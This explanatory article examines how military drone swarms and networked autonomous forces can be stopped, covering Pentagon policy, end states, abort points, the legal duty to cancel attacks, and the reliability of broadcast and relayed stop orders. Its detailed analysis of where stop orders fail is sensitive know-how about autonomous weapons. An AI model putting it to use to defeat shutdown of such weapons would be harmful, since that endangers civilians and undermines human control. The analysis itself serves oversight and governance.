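# Deactivating drone swarms and networked autonomous forces

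## How drone swarms are organised and what the rules on stopping them demand

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed machines that coordinate towards a common goal and that people direct as a group rather than one by one. The machines may fly, drive or sail, and they may carry weapons, sensors or only radios. Armed forces want swarms because many cheap machines can search a wide area at once, or reach a target in greater numbers than its defences can handle. Someone may need to stop a swarm after launch because its software has misidentified a bus as a military lorry, or because a commander has learned that the target was a mistake.

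Stopping a single drone involves one operator and one machine. In a swarm, the stop order (any message telling machines to cease some or all of what they are doing) has to take effect on many machines, called units here, while they share decisions over unreliable radio links. Military policy uses two verbs for the result. "Disengage" means to break off an attack or task while the machine keeps running, and "deactivate" means to switch off a function, or the whole machine, so that it cannot resume by itself.

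According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon plans to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, the US Autonomous Warfare Command, with an initial capability by 1 October 2027. Congress still has to authorise the command. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons but did not settle whether the rules will be legally binding ("U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty", *The Science Diplomat*, November 2026). Forces may therefore field many more coordinated machines before any written rule defines what it means to stop them.

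### What counts as a swarm

"Swarm" has no agreed definition among diplomats, companies or engineers, according to *Robotic Swarms*, a brief from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The brief's working definition is a multi-robot system whose robots coordinate their actions to work collectively towards a goal. Two units can be enough, and there is no upper limit. In *The Question of Swarms Control*, a policy paper on European military research, Verbruggen (2019) describes a swarm as a configuration rather than a type of machine, so the same quadcopter could fly alone one day and in a swarm the next. A swarm may mix different models and include a crewed aircraft or fixed sensors.

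Verbruggen's definition separates swarms from multi-robot systems, in which an operator controls each unit individually, whereas UNIDIR's treats a swarm as one type of multi-robot system. Many roboticists don't call a group a swarm if it has a central planner. Verbruggen includes such groups because policy discussions usually do. It makes sense to include them here too, since fifty armed drones need a stop order just as much with a central planner as without one.

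All these usages require coordination among the machines themselves. Fifty drones that take off together, each on its own pre-loaded route or under its own pilot, are a salvo. Verbruggen suggests calling such attacks "proto-swarms". UNIDIR mentions a related case, in which Israeli forces used drones to trick Syrian radars into registering attacking aircraft, though nobody described those drones as operating as a swarm. Each drone in a salvo needs its own stop order on its own link, and halting one has no effect on the others. Stopping a swarm may be easier in one respect, because a single order may pass from unit to unit. But when one unit fails, others can take over its work, which Verbruggen counts among a swarm's main benefits.

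A networked force is a wider set of machines (sensors, planners, relays, weapons) that act together over a network, whether or not they move as a swarm. Suppose a camera drone finds a rocket launcher, software in a command vehicle matches it with a weapon, a second drone relays the message, and a battery 40 kilometres away fires. These machines do not travel together, but the shot depends on all of them. Stopping such a force may therefore mean halting a machine that carries no weapon. Verbruggen includes unarmed swarms for a similar reason, because the information they collect can lead to a deadly attack.

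### Who decides inside a swarm

Verbruggen distinguishes four ways of organising a swarm, two with a central planner and two without. Twenty drones searching a forest for a missing patrol can illustrate how they differ.

Under centralised control, one leader commands every unit. It divides the map into squares, assigns one to each drone and reassigns them as reports arrive. According to UNIDIR, the drones collaborate only through this central controller. These swarms find good-enough solutions quickly, and people can plan their behaviour in advance. However, according to Verbruggen, they are vulnerable to the loss of the leader, need a lot of computation and distribute commands slowly.

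Hierarchical coordination adds layers. A planner at the top assigns each of four squad leaders a quarter of the forest, and each squad leader divides its quarter among its drones. A human operator may also send commands to several leaders instead of one.

Under consensus, the units decide as a group by exchanging messages, without a leader. They use a vote or an auction, both of which are calculations. In an auction, for example, one drone detects smoke in a clearing and broadcasts the task of inspecting it. Every drone computes a bid from its distance and remaining battery, all of them compare the bids by the same rule, and the drone with the best bid goes.

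In emergent coordination, each drone chooses its own next move by following a few local rules, such as keeping thirty metres from its neighbours and turning towards ground that none of them is covering. A search pattern arises from these many small adjustments, without any decision being made for the swarm as a whole. UNIDIR compares this to a jazz ensemble in which each musician responds to the others.

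UNIDIR instead separates how a human command enters the swarm from how the units then coordinate. For instance, an operator can broadcast one command to the entire group and leave the drones to work out the details by auction. This distinction is useful for stopping a swarm, because even one with no leader can have a single channel for outside orders. UNIDIR also describes swarms in which every unit carries a library of ready-made behaviours and the operator selects one to run. A designer could make stopping one of these behaviours.

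The two leaderless forms suit a battlefield best. They need less bandwidth and less constant contact with the operator, and an enemy cannot disable them by destroying one machine. But Verbruggen warns that they are harder to predict, because each unit acts on local information without a view of the whole swarm. A swarm that can keep operating after an enemy cuts its links can also do so after its own side loses contact, which is a problem for anyone who may need to stop it. Verbruggen and UNIDIR were writing before forces flew swarms in combat, about prototypes mostly in laboratories, simulations and simplified outdoor trials. Their account of the trade-off therefore rests more on how the designs work than on experience in the field.

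### The demand to disengage or deactivate

In February 2020 the US Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for the department's use of AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The governable principle requires engineers to build AI capabilities that fulfil their intended functions and can detect and avoid unintended consequences. It also requires "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

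Those words now appear in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued the first version in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The directive covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Autonomous systems, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Semi-autonomous systems engage only targets that an operator has selected.

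The Department of Defense's additions to the principle mostly concern the operator's controls. The interface must provide "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions". For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, three senior officials must verify that the interface provides both before the weapon is fielded, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must end the attack or get further operator input. This rule matters mainly for units that are out of contact.

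Under the directive, a weapon that operators can stop may also face less review. An "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon is designed to let operators intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". These weapons can skip the senior review if they defend bases, crewed platforms or other drones, and select only equipment as targets. The Department of Defense expressly includes some networked defences in that exemption, so the developer of a defensive swarm has a practical reason to classify it as operator-supervised. The accuracy of that label depends on what it means to terminate an engagement when a hundred units may be engaging at once.

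The Department of Defense excludes unarmed platforms from the directive, so its requirements may not cover the camera drone and the relay drone in the earlier example, even though the weapon depends on them. The governable principle is broader in that it covers AI capabilities in general, but it may not cover a swarm whose drones run only a few hand-written spacing rules. If those drones are armed, the rest of the directive would still apply.

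### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. As of early December 2026, no new version appears to be public, though one may exist, so the January 2023 wording is still the best available guide to what the Pentagon requires.

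Expectations for the rewrite differed. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Mike Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped write the previous administration's policies, saw more continuity than change in the memorandum. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, thought three months was enough time for modest revisions but not for a sweeping one. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) was more worried. In a letter to the defence secretary, he listed as one of the directive's achievements that autonomous weapons "allow for termination", and asked what would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding or cut testing short.

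The memorandum sets its own requirement, which could shape the new text. The White House wants military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This is looser than requiring the ability to disengage or deactivate a system, because sending a swarm to a different area or correcting its software would count as corrective action, and neither has to involve stopping it. Under the memorandum, no company or adversary may have the means to disable an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, which would rule out a manufacturer's private off switch.

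### What the wording leaves open for many units

Neither the directive nor the memorandum mentions swarms. The Department of Defense defines a "specific target group", such as a flight of enemy aircraft or a flotilla, but has no matching term for a group of weapons. For "weapon system", it refers readers to its dictionary of military terms. If three of a hundred armed drones searching for military vehicles begin to track civilian lorries, it is unclear whether the system showing unintended behaviour is each of those three drones or the whole swarm.

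If each drone is a system, the operator has to deactivate the three faulty drones. That may achieve little, because the other ninety-seven probably run the same software and may take over their tasks. If the swarm is the system, three faulty drones are grounds for halting all hundred, which a commander in the middle of a battle will hesitate to do. The directive's phrase "system functions" also permits the operator to switch off weapon release across the whole swarm and leave the drones flying, but the directive does not require designers to provide that option.

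In a swarm with emergent coordination, every drone can follow its rules correctly while the group does something nobody wanted, such as crowding over a village because each drone is keeping its distance from the next. Only the group shows unintended behaviour, so if the duty to deactivate is applied to each drone separately, there is nothing to deactivate. The Department of Defense requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", but it does not connect this requirement to the duty to disengage or deactivate. Such failures are also hard to recognise. Verbruggen credits leaderless swarms with finding new solutions to the problems people set them, and an operator at a control station may not be able to tell a new solution from a malfunction.

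The wording also doesn't specify how many units must stop. A standard that looks strict for a single drone can be lax for a swarm. Suppose each of a hundred drones has a 99 per cent chance of stopping when it should, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stop is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. To make a complete stop 99 per cent likely, each drone could fail only about once in 10,000 orders. If failures share a cause, such as jamming, complete stops become more frequent at the same reliability per drone, but a failed stop can leave many drones active together. The closest the directive comes to a threshold is its definition of minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. The Department of Defense attaches no number to "acceptable levels".

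The governable principle does not set a time limit either. The definition of operator-supervised weapons comes closer because it sets a limit of unacceptable damage, but that limit depends on how much harm the weapon can do before it stops, and in a swarm the harm adds up across units. A ten-second delay in stopping one armed drone puts at most a few targets at risk, while the same delay with a hundred could allow dozens of attacks. It is also unclear when to start measuring the delay. An operator who has been supervising a swarm from a distance needs time to work out what has gone wrong before sending any order, and Verbruggen considers rushed decisions and errors especially likely during this change from supervision to intervention.

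Last, someone has to confirm that the stop worked. The Department of Defense requires feedback on "system status" but does not specify whether that means one indicator for the swarm or a report from every unit, and it does not assign anyone to declare a stop complete. UNIDIR considers direct control of individual units in a swarm counterproductive and most likely impossible, so human involvement has to be at the level of the group. A display designed on that principle could show the swarm as halted while two of its hundred drones were still flying towards a target.

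## What a unit does when it is told to stop

A unit's end state is the condition it settles into after obeying a stop order, such as circling or lying in a field with its motors off. The Pentagon's two verbs, "disengage" and "deactivate", cover most end states but don't specify which one a unit should enter. A drone that holds its fire and flies on has disengaged, while one that has had its power cut or been blown up has been deactivated. If the order doesn't specify an end state, the unit enters the one its programmers chose, perhaps years earlier and with a different battlefield in mind.

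### End states from mildest to most severe

| End state | What it prevents | What it risks | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire and keep flying | New attacks by that unit | The unit stays armed and can still pass targets to others | Yes, with one order |
| Circle | New attacks, and movement into new areas | Collisions, enemy fire, and an empty battery or tank | Yes, while energy lasts |
| Return | Any further presence over the target area | Armed machines fly over friendly troops and may reveal the launch site | Yes, until too little energy remains to go back |
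| Land | Further flight | Capture, and a live warhead on the ground | Only if the unit can take off again |
| Make the weapon safe | Detonation, deliberate or accidental | A fault may leave the warhead live while the display shows it as safe | Depends on the fuze |
| Cut power | All powered activity, including radio | An aircraft falls, and the unit can no longer report where it is | Rarely in flight; on the ground, someone may have to reach the machine |
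| Self-destruct | Capture and later use | Blast and fragments, or a damaged live warhead if the charge fails | No |

A more severe end state is not always safer. When an armed quadcopter is above a crowded market, holding fire harms nobody, but cutting its power drops it and its warhead onto the stalls.

Some of these end states concern movement and others concern the weapon, so a complete order has to cover both. A drone can circle with a live warhead or a safe one. Before it returns, its crew will want the warhead made safe, because they have to pick the drone up. Holding fire leaves the sensors running, so the camera drone in the earlier rocket-launcher example could keep supplying targets to the battery. To prevent that, the operator has to switch off the drone's reporting, which is a partial stop.

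An armed drone that lands when told to stop is an explosive hazard on the ground. Its warhead may have armed in flight, and a hard landing can damage the fuze. A farmer or child who finds it cannot tell whether it is live. If eighty armed drones come down across several square kilometres, a disposal team has to find and clear each one, and the danger may outlast the battle.

Sending many units into the same end state at once creates problems that a single drone does not have. If ninety drones all return, they will reach the recovery site together, and if they all circle, they need different heights or different areas. In a swarm with emergent coordination, the spacing rules also keep the drones from hitting one another, so an operator who switches off the coordination software to stop the swarm could cause collisions.

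### What each platform can do

A fixed-wing aircraft needs forward speed to stay up, so the closest it can come to stopping is to circle. Loitering munitions, weapons that circle over an area before diving into a target and exploding, vary widely in how long they can do this. The American Switchblade 300 Block 20, which is light enough for an infantryman to carry, has 10 to 15 minutes of loiter time, according to AeroVironment's product page. The Israeli Harpy, a much larger weapon that attacks radars, can fly for nine hours, according to *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023).

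When that time runs out, the operator needs a second end state. Bode and Watts describe loitering munitions as expendable, and a weapon built for one flight may have no way to land. If a Switchblade 300 has found no target when its battery runs low, one option is to destroy it in flight, according to the reference article *AeroVironment Switchblade*.

A multicopter can hover while the operator decides what to do, but hovering uses power. If nobody decides before power runs low, the drone has to come down roughly where it is. The hovering munitions that Bode and Watts describe, the Israeli Spike Firefly and Rotem, could easily come down on a street or a roof, since their makers market them for fighting in cities.

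Ground vehicles and boats can halt most easily. A ground vehicle can stand still for days with its motor off, although an enemy may walk up and take its weapon, radio and software. A boat can stop its engine, but wind and current will carry it, possibly into a shipping lane, unless it anchors or uses power to hold its position.

Undersea vehicles are the hardest to stop on command. Seawater blocks most radio signals, so a submerged unit may not receive the order until it surfaces or comes within range of an underwater sound link. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper by former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work for the Washington think tank CNAS, describes an early example, a deep-water mine called CAPTOR that the US fielded in 1979. Once activated, it listened for enemy submarines and released a torpedo at them without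 any human oversight. Its location made it safe, because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. Relying on location for safety doesn't work as well for a swarm that moves.

### The commitment point

The commitment point is the moment in an attack after which a stop order can no longer prevent the effect. For an artillery shell, it is the moment of firing. A loitering munition reaches it much later, because it can still steer and receive commands during most of its dive. Until then, it can pull up and go back to circling, a capability manufacturers call an abort or "wave-off".

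Several manufacturers advertise the ability to abort an attack. AeroVironment's current data sheet for a larger Switchblade, *Switchblade 600 Block 2* (2026), lists a patented wave-off and a "recommit capability". In an announcement carried by ASDNews as *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020), the company said that operators who see non-combatants near the target can abort "at any time" and then attack the same target or another. Israel Aerospace Industries' brochure *HAROP* (2025) describes a munition under remote human supervision that "may be aborted if required". According to Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*, the same company promised control of the smaller Mini Harpy "up to the last moment", including the power to cease an attack at any stage.

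"At any time" and "at any stage" cannot be strictly true, since a diving aircraft needs some distance to turn away. *AeroVironment Switchblade* puts the limit for the Switchblade 300 at a few seconds before impact. The Switchblade 600 sprints at 185 kilometres per hour, or about 51 metres per second, according to AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600 Block 2* product page. Suppose it can abort until three seconds before impact, the order takes one second to arrive, and the operator needs two seconds to notice a bus and press the button. The bus then has to be in view at least six seconds before impact, when the missile is still about 300 metres away. A bus travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers more than 80 metres in six seconds, so it may still be out of view at that point.

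A weapon that can no longer pull up may still be able to steer away from its target. In April 1999 NATO told reporters that a pilot had launched a guided weapon at a radar in Yugoslavia, noticed a church nearby, and steered the weapon into some woods, where it exploded harmlessly. Swarm designers could therefore set two commitment points, one after which the explosion can't be prevented and a later one after which it can't be moved away from the target. The second is useful only if there is somewhere safe to send the weapon.

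Descriptions of these abort features come mostly from sales material, which is better evidence that a feature exists than that it works in combat. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions and found that, for most of them, manufacturers say operators authorise each strike and can call it off. They also found too little public information to establish how much control operators exercise in combat.

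An abort also leaves a unit able to attack again. The Harpy can automatically break off an attack if the radar it is homing on shuts down. It then returns to its loiter pattern and keeps searching, and it may attack the next radar that matches its settings. For weapons with an operator, "recommit" similarly saves an expensive munition for another attempt. If the units of a swarm choose their own targets, a wave-off without an order to hold fire may only redirect the attack to another target.

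### One order to a hundred units

Suppose a commander learns that a swarm of 100 armed drones is attacking the wrong convoy. Sixty drones are searching, 25 are on their way to targets, 10 are in their final dive, and 5 have already exploded or crashed. The operator broadcasts a single order to hold fire and circle. Every working drone receives it one second later and obeys at once.

Suppose also that the ten diving drones are due to hit one second apart, the first of them half a second after the operator presses the button. As before, a drone can abort until three seconds before impact. With the one-second delay, any drone due to hit within four seconds of the order can no longer abort, so four drones strike and six pull up. If the operator waits another three seconds before pressing the button, seven of the ten strike, not counting any of the other 25 that have begun to dive in the meantime.

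| Phase | Units | What the order does | When a unit counts as stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 60 | All circle with fire held | It no longer selects targets or accepts tasks |
| On the way to a target | 25 | All turn away and circle | It has dropped its target, and no other unit has taken it over |
| Final dive | 10 | Six pull up and circle, four hit | It is circling with fire held, or the operator knows where it struck |
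| Already spent | 5 | Nothing | The operator knows whether the warhead exploded |

No equipment failed in this example, yet people on the ground saw four explosions after the order went out. The stop failed if "stopped" means that no drone strikes after the order, but it worked if "stopped" means that every drone short of its commitment point broke off. An investigator using the first definition would look for a fault that does not exist. Under the second, a manufacturer could set the commitment point very early and still claim a perfect record. A usable standard would have to define "stopped" for each phase and specify how late in the dive a drone must still be able to abort.

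The order also leaves 91 armed drones in the air. If they have the Switchblade 300's loiter time, the operator has at most 15 minutes to choose a second end state for them, and probably less because they have already been flying.

Calling off the diving drones one at a time would have been even slower. Bode and Watts cite a claim by WB Group, which makes the Warmate munition, that one operator can control up to ten of its weapons in a coordinated attack. They warn that this work can quickly overload a person. A separate abort button for each drone would be of little use to an operator watching ten dives that will end within ten seconds.

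### The legal duty to cancel or suspend

The law sometimes requires a unit to stop an attack. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, provides that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one, that it has special protection, or that the attack may be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists the duty as a rule of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

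A unit that circles and holds its fire would suspend an attack, and one that lands or destroys itself would cancel it, so the milder end states can for a while satisfy the duty to suspend or cancel an attack. It is harder to say what that duty requires once a weapon can no longer be recalled. According to SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, nobody disputes that autonomous weapons must comply with the law of war, but how its rules apply to them remains partly unclear or contested.

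One answer is that the duty to call off an unlawful attack ends at launch. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, points out that some attacks, such as a missile launch or a shot from a field gun, cannot be cancelled once they have begun. Until the launch, the people responsible must keep checking and call the attack off if it becomes unlawful. Yet Jensen also argues that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, whether the evidence comes from outside or from the weapon's own sensors, and that governments should check this when they review new weapons.

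For a swarm, those two positions are hard to combine, because "launch" could mean take-off or the start of each dive. If it means take-off, the duty had lapsed for all hundred drones before the commander learned of the mistake. If it means the dive, the duty still covered the 85 drones that had not begun one. The second reading fits Jensen's argument better, since a capacity to cancel would have little purpose if the duty ended at take-off. But even that reading leaves out the six diving drones that could still pull up, so it would make more sense to tie the duty to the commitment point.

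*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (ICRC, 2025) says that attackers must do everything feasible to cancel an unlawful attack, where "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. Nobody would have to recall the four drones that could no longer be recalled. But the commander might have had to choose a different weapon at the outset, if one that allowed someone to intervene was available and would have reduced the harm to civilians. The ICRC also wants designers to let users monitor an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time. If a weapon doesn't allow this, it must be able to destroy or neutralise itself and must have a backup that deactivates it once it has served its military purpose. In the ICRC's view, these features alone do not fulfil the attacker's duty to take precautions.

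Work rejects any blanket requirement that operators supervise weapons in real time and be able to deactivate them. The example in CNAS is a bomb that releases 40 small munitions that each find their own armoured vehicle within seconds. Supervising them would take 40 operators. Work calls such a policy "neither realistic nor desirable" and warns that it could push commanders towards unguided weapons that kill more civilians.

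The staffing argument is weaker against a swarm stop than against individual supervision, because one person can broadcast one order to all 40. The argument about time is stronger, because a munition that strikes within seconds of release may leave no time for an order, but it does not apply to drones that circle for 50 minutes first. Work's own history includes LOCAAS, a loitering weapon that the Pentagon developed and tested but never fielded because its leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high. Work writes that a data link could have solved the problem but would have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

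The share of a swarm that Work's objection applies to depends partly on how the commander times the attack. In the example, one drone hits per second, so no more than four are ever beyond recall at once. If the commander instead timed all hundred to hit together to overwhelm a defence, an order sent five seconds before impact would recall all of them, but one sent three seconds before would recall none.

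## Getting the stop order to every unit

When the operator recalled the hundred drones from the wrong convoy, every working drone received the order one second later. Orders reach real swarms less reliably, because radio links lose messages, and hills, buildings and distance block them. The operator can broadcast a stop order directly to every unit, pass it down through leaders, or send it to a few units that relay it to their neighbours.

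The table compares these routes for 100 units, assuming each transmission takes 0.4 seconds and none fails. A hop is one step from a sender to a receiver.

| Route | Delay | Messages | What cuts units off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct broadcast | 0.4 seconds | 1 | Terrain, distance or a failed transmitter |
| Ten leaders with nine followers each | 0.8 seconds | 11 | A leader that fails or misses the order |
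| Relay, each unit forwarding once to all its neighbours | 0.4 seconds per hop | 101 | A gap wider than the radio range |
| Relay by gossip, each unit telling one random other per round | About 5 seconds | 500 to 600 | The same gap, or units that stop passing the order on too soon |

The 0.4 seconds comes from *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026), which reports roughly 300 to 500 milliseconds per broadcast in outdoor flights of eight small drones. The messages described where each drone could be over the next four seconds, so a short stop order might travel faster. But a hundred drones sharing a radio channel would have to wait for one another more often than eight do. Such measurements are rare. Of 330 recent swarm papers that Phillips and colleagues surveyed, only 8 per cent included any outdoor experiment,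 and 1 per cent used more than three drones.

### Direct broadcast

Broadcasting is the simplest method. One transmitter sends one message, however large the swarm is. Every unit in range receives it at about the same time, and no unit depends on another to pass it on.

If each of 100 units independently receives a broadcast with probability 0.95, an average of 5 units will miss it. The chance that all 100 receive it is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent, so a stop order sent only once will almost always miss at least one unit.

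Repeating the order helps a great deal if each attempt is independent of the last. The probability that a unit misses three broadcasts in a row is then 0.05 cubed, or 1 in 8,000, and the chance that all 100 units hear at least one is about 98.8 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for two broadcasts. But a drone that hears only the third broadcast gets the order 0.8 seconds later than one that hears the first, which is long enough for a diving drone to pass its commitment point.

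A figure of 0.95 may be optimistic. *Hybrid MAC Protocol with Integrated Multi-Layered Security for Resource-Constrained UAV Swarm Communications* (2025) describes a network for small drones that delivered 92 per cent of messages in good conditions, and 70 per cent when some units dropped messages instead of forwarding them. Three attempts would reach all 100 units about 95 per cent of the time at the higher delivery rate, but only about 6 per cent of the time at the lower one, and even that assumes the repeats don't all pass through the same faulty unit.

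Links also vary from moment to moment. *Designing, Deployment and Field Testing of C2Stack for Networked Intelligent Software-Defined UAVs* (2026), a field study of a drone command network, found that the data rate fluctuated widely even when the transmitter and receiver were only 30 metres apart. The researchers expect reliable links to become harder to maintain as the network grows, and are building a 30-drone fleet to investigate.

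If 10 of the 100 units are behind a hill that blocks the operator's signal, three broadcasts will still reach all of the other 90 about 98.9 per cent of the time, but the ten behind the hill will receive none, however many are sent. This problem may not show up in the average reception rate. If 95 units always receive the signal and 5 never do, the average is 95 per cent, just as in the first example, but repeating the order reaches no additional units. Engineers therefore need to record which units miss each message as well as how many.

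Units behind a hill need another signal path, such as a transmitter on a high-flying aircraft. A separate radio can help with other problems, such as a crowded channel. Phillips and colleagues gave each drone a second, long-range radio that carried only traffic with ground control. It had little bandwidth, but a stop order needs very little. They had also found centralised collision checking too unreliable over their drones' lightweight radios. Collision checking needs a constant flow of data from every drone, so their result does not rule out sending a stop order from one central point.

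### Passing the order down through leaders

If a swarm has ten leaders with nine followers each, the operator first sends the order to the leaders, and each leader then repeats it to its own group. Because leaders fly close to their followers, weak radios may be good enough for the second step, and a leader above a ridge can reach followers on the far side.

Suppose an operator sends the stop order to 10 leaders, each leader relays it to nine followers, and each link works independently with probability 0.95. The chance that all 100 units hear the order is 0.6 per cent, the same as if the operator sent it to each unit directly, because all 100 links have to work either way. However, relaying raises the average number of units that miss the order from 5 to about 9, because when a leader misses it, its nine followers do too.

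Leaders can reduce these losses by keeping a list of their followers and repeating the order until each one acknowledges it. *SwarmUpdate* (Geng, Givigi and colleagues, 2025) used this method to send software updates to simulated swarms. An "updater" drone sends the update to the leaders, which pass it to their followers, and each recipient must acknowledge every packet of data before the sender moves on. In the simulations, every drone received the update up to 47.7 per cent sooner than with gossip. Two cycles are enough to update a hundred drones if each sender can serve ten at a time.

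Those speeds are an uncertain guide to how quickly a stop order would spread. An update consists of many packets, which the leaders in this system fly to the updater to collect, while a stop order fits into one message. The updater also waits for every leader, so one unreachable leader holds up the whole swarm until a time limit expires. Its group then appoints a replacement and the process restarts. No time limit expired in the simulations, so the reported speeds do not include this delay. To stop the swarm, the operator should send the order to the nine leaders that respond without waiting for the tenth.

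In Geng and colleagues' system, leaders also remove unresponsive followers from their lists and carry on. This makes sense for a software update, since one drone with old software need not delay the rest. In a stop, it would erase the record of the drone that the operator needs to find.

Adding layers lets operators command more units, but each layer adds delay and another set of leaders that can fail. Verbruggen notes that status reports passing through leaders are delayed in the same way, and that in most situations operators cannot expect to communicate reliably with every unit.

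### Relay from neighbour to neighbour

In the simplest relay, each unit that receives the order for the first time transmits it once to every unit in range. The order then gets past a hill if a chain of working links leads over or around it. Ten hops take about four seconds. If many neighbours forward the order at the same instant, their signals can interfere, so designers may make each unit wait a short random time before forwarding it.

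Relay works well as a supplement to broadcasting. In the hill example, one broadcast reaches about 85 of the 90 units in view, and those units then forward the order. If each drone behind the hill is in range of three informed drones, and each link works independently with probability 0.95, a given drone misses all three transmissions only 1 time in 8,000.

Much of the mathematics of relaying comes from a simpler scheme called gossip. In each round, every informed unit tells one other unit, chosen at random. Demers, Gealy and colleagues (1989), in *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance*, used gossip at Xerox to keep copies of a directory consistent across several hundred servers. They estimated that news starting at one unit reaches all n units in about log2(n) + ln(n) rounds, plus a small constant. For 100 units, that is 6.6 + 4.6, or roughly 11 rounds.

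Each term describes one phase. At first, almost every message reaches a unit that has not yet received the order, so the number of units that have it doubles each round, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on. Reaching 100 units this way takes log2(100) rounds. Near the end, most messages go to units that already have the order. Each remaining unit has about a 37 per cent chance of receiving no message in a round, so the number without the order shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 each round. Reaching them all takes about ln(100) more rounds.

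In *Asymptotics for Push on the Complete Graph*, Daknama, Panagiotou and Reisser (2020) calculated that the constant is about 1.18. The average for 100 units is therefore 12.4 rounds, or about five seconds at 0.4 seconds per round. Their formula implies that about one attempt in a hundred will still be incomplete after 16 rounds, so a designer who needs a dependable time limit should plan for the slow cases.

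Since no unit can detect when every unit has received the order, each needs a rule for when to stop passing it on. Demers and colleagues simulated 1,000 sites, where each site stopped passing on news after contacting a set number of sites that already had it.

| Wasted contacts before a site goes quiet | Sites that never hear | Messages per site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 3.7% | 3.3 |
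| 3 | 1.1% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.12% | 6.7 |

Under all these settings, the last site to receive the news got it after about 17 rounds, so the more persistent settings sent more messages but took hardly any longer. Even the most persistent setting missed about one of the thousand sites, so Demers and colleagues recommended a slower backup in which sites regularly compare records with a random partner.

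The backup works better if drones without the stop order request updates. Suppose 90 of 100 drones have the order. If each of the 90 sends it to one random drone, about 4 of the other 10 will still lack it after one round. If each of the 10 instead requests the latest order from a random drone, only about 1 will still lack it. Every drone should therefore request updates from its neighbours at regular intervals, even when it has no sign of having missed an order.

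Repeating the stop order too often can also keep it from reaching every unit. When two Xerox servers disagreed, they used to mail the correct entry to every site. For a directory stored at 300 sites, this could produce 90,000 messages a night, which overwhelmed the network and disrupted email and file transfers. A hundred drones doing the same could send about 10,000 messages over the channel that carries the stop order.

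### Limited range and gaps in the network

The gossip estimate assumes that every unit can reach every other. Fountoulakis, Huber and Panagiotou (2009), in *The Speed of Broadcasting in Random Networks*, proved that in large networks gossip takes almost the same number of rounds even when most links are missing at random, provided that units have well over ln(n) links each on average. *Robustness of Randomized Rumour Spreading* (2019) discusses a similar result for other networks whose links are spread evenly.

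Limited radio range, however, cuts all of a drone's links to distant drones and leaves its links to nearby ones. *Efficient broadcast on random geometric graphs*, a mathematical study of gossip with limited range, proves that the number of rounds needed to spread a message grows with the width of the network in hops. The proof guarantees delivery only within the largest connected group. If 100 drones patrol a 50-kilometre border with a radio range of 2 kilometres, an order needs at least 25 hops to get from one end to the other, which takes at least ten seconds even if every transmission succeeds.

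Mathematicians have also calculated how densely units must be packed for a relayed order to reach them all. If n units are scattered at random, each needs more than ln(n) neighbours on average, or more than 4.6 for a swarm of 100. Mao and Anderson (2012), in *Connectivity of Large Wireless Networks under A Generic Connection Model*, studied networks in which the average number of neighbours is ln(n) + b, for a constant b. As these networks grow, the probability that no unit is isolated approaches e^(−e^(−b)).

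Suppose 100 drones are scattered over a square 10 kilometres on each side. With a radio range of 1.21 kilometres, each drone has 4.6 neighbours on average, and the formula gives a 37 per cent chance that none is isolated. A range of 1.71 kilometres doubles the number of neighbours and raises the chance to 99 per cent. The chance would be lower in a real swarm of this size, because drones near the edge of the area have fewer neighbours.

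Each drone needs to maintain links to more of its nearest neighbours as the swarm grows. As *An Improved Lower Bound to the Number of Neighbors Required* recounts, any fixed number eventually leaves a growing network disconnected. A number that keeps twenty drones connected may therefore fail with two hundred. Flying at different altitudes does not remove the problem, since *Connectivity of Large Scale Networks* (2011) reports similar results in three dimensions.

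Mao and Anderson also found that, close to this threshold, a large random network consists of one big group and some lone units. If a swarm were scattered at random, most of the drones that relaying cannot reach would therefore be alone. But swarms do not scatter at random, and a squad searching a valley can lose contact with the rest all at once. A split of the network into groups that cannot reach one another is called a partition.

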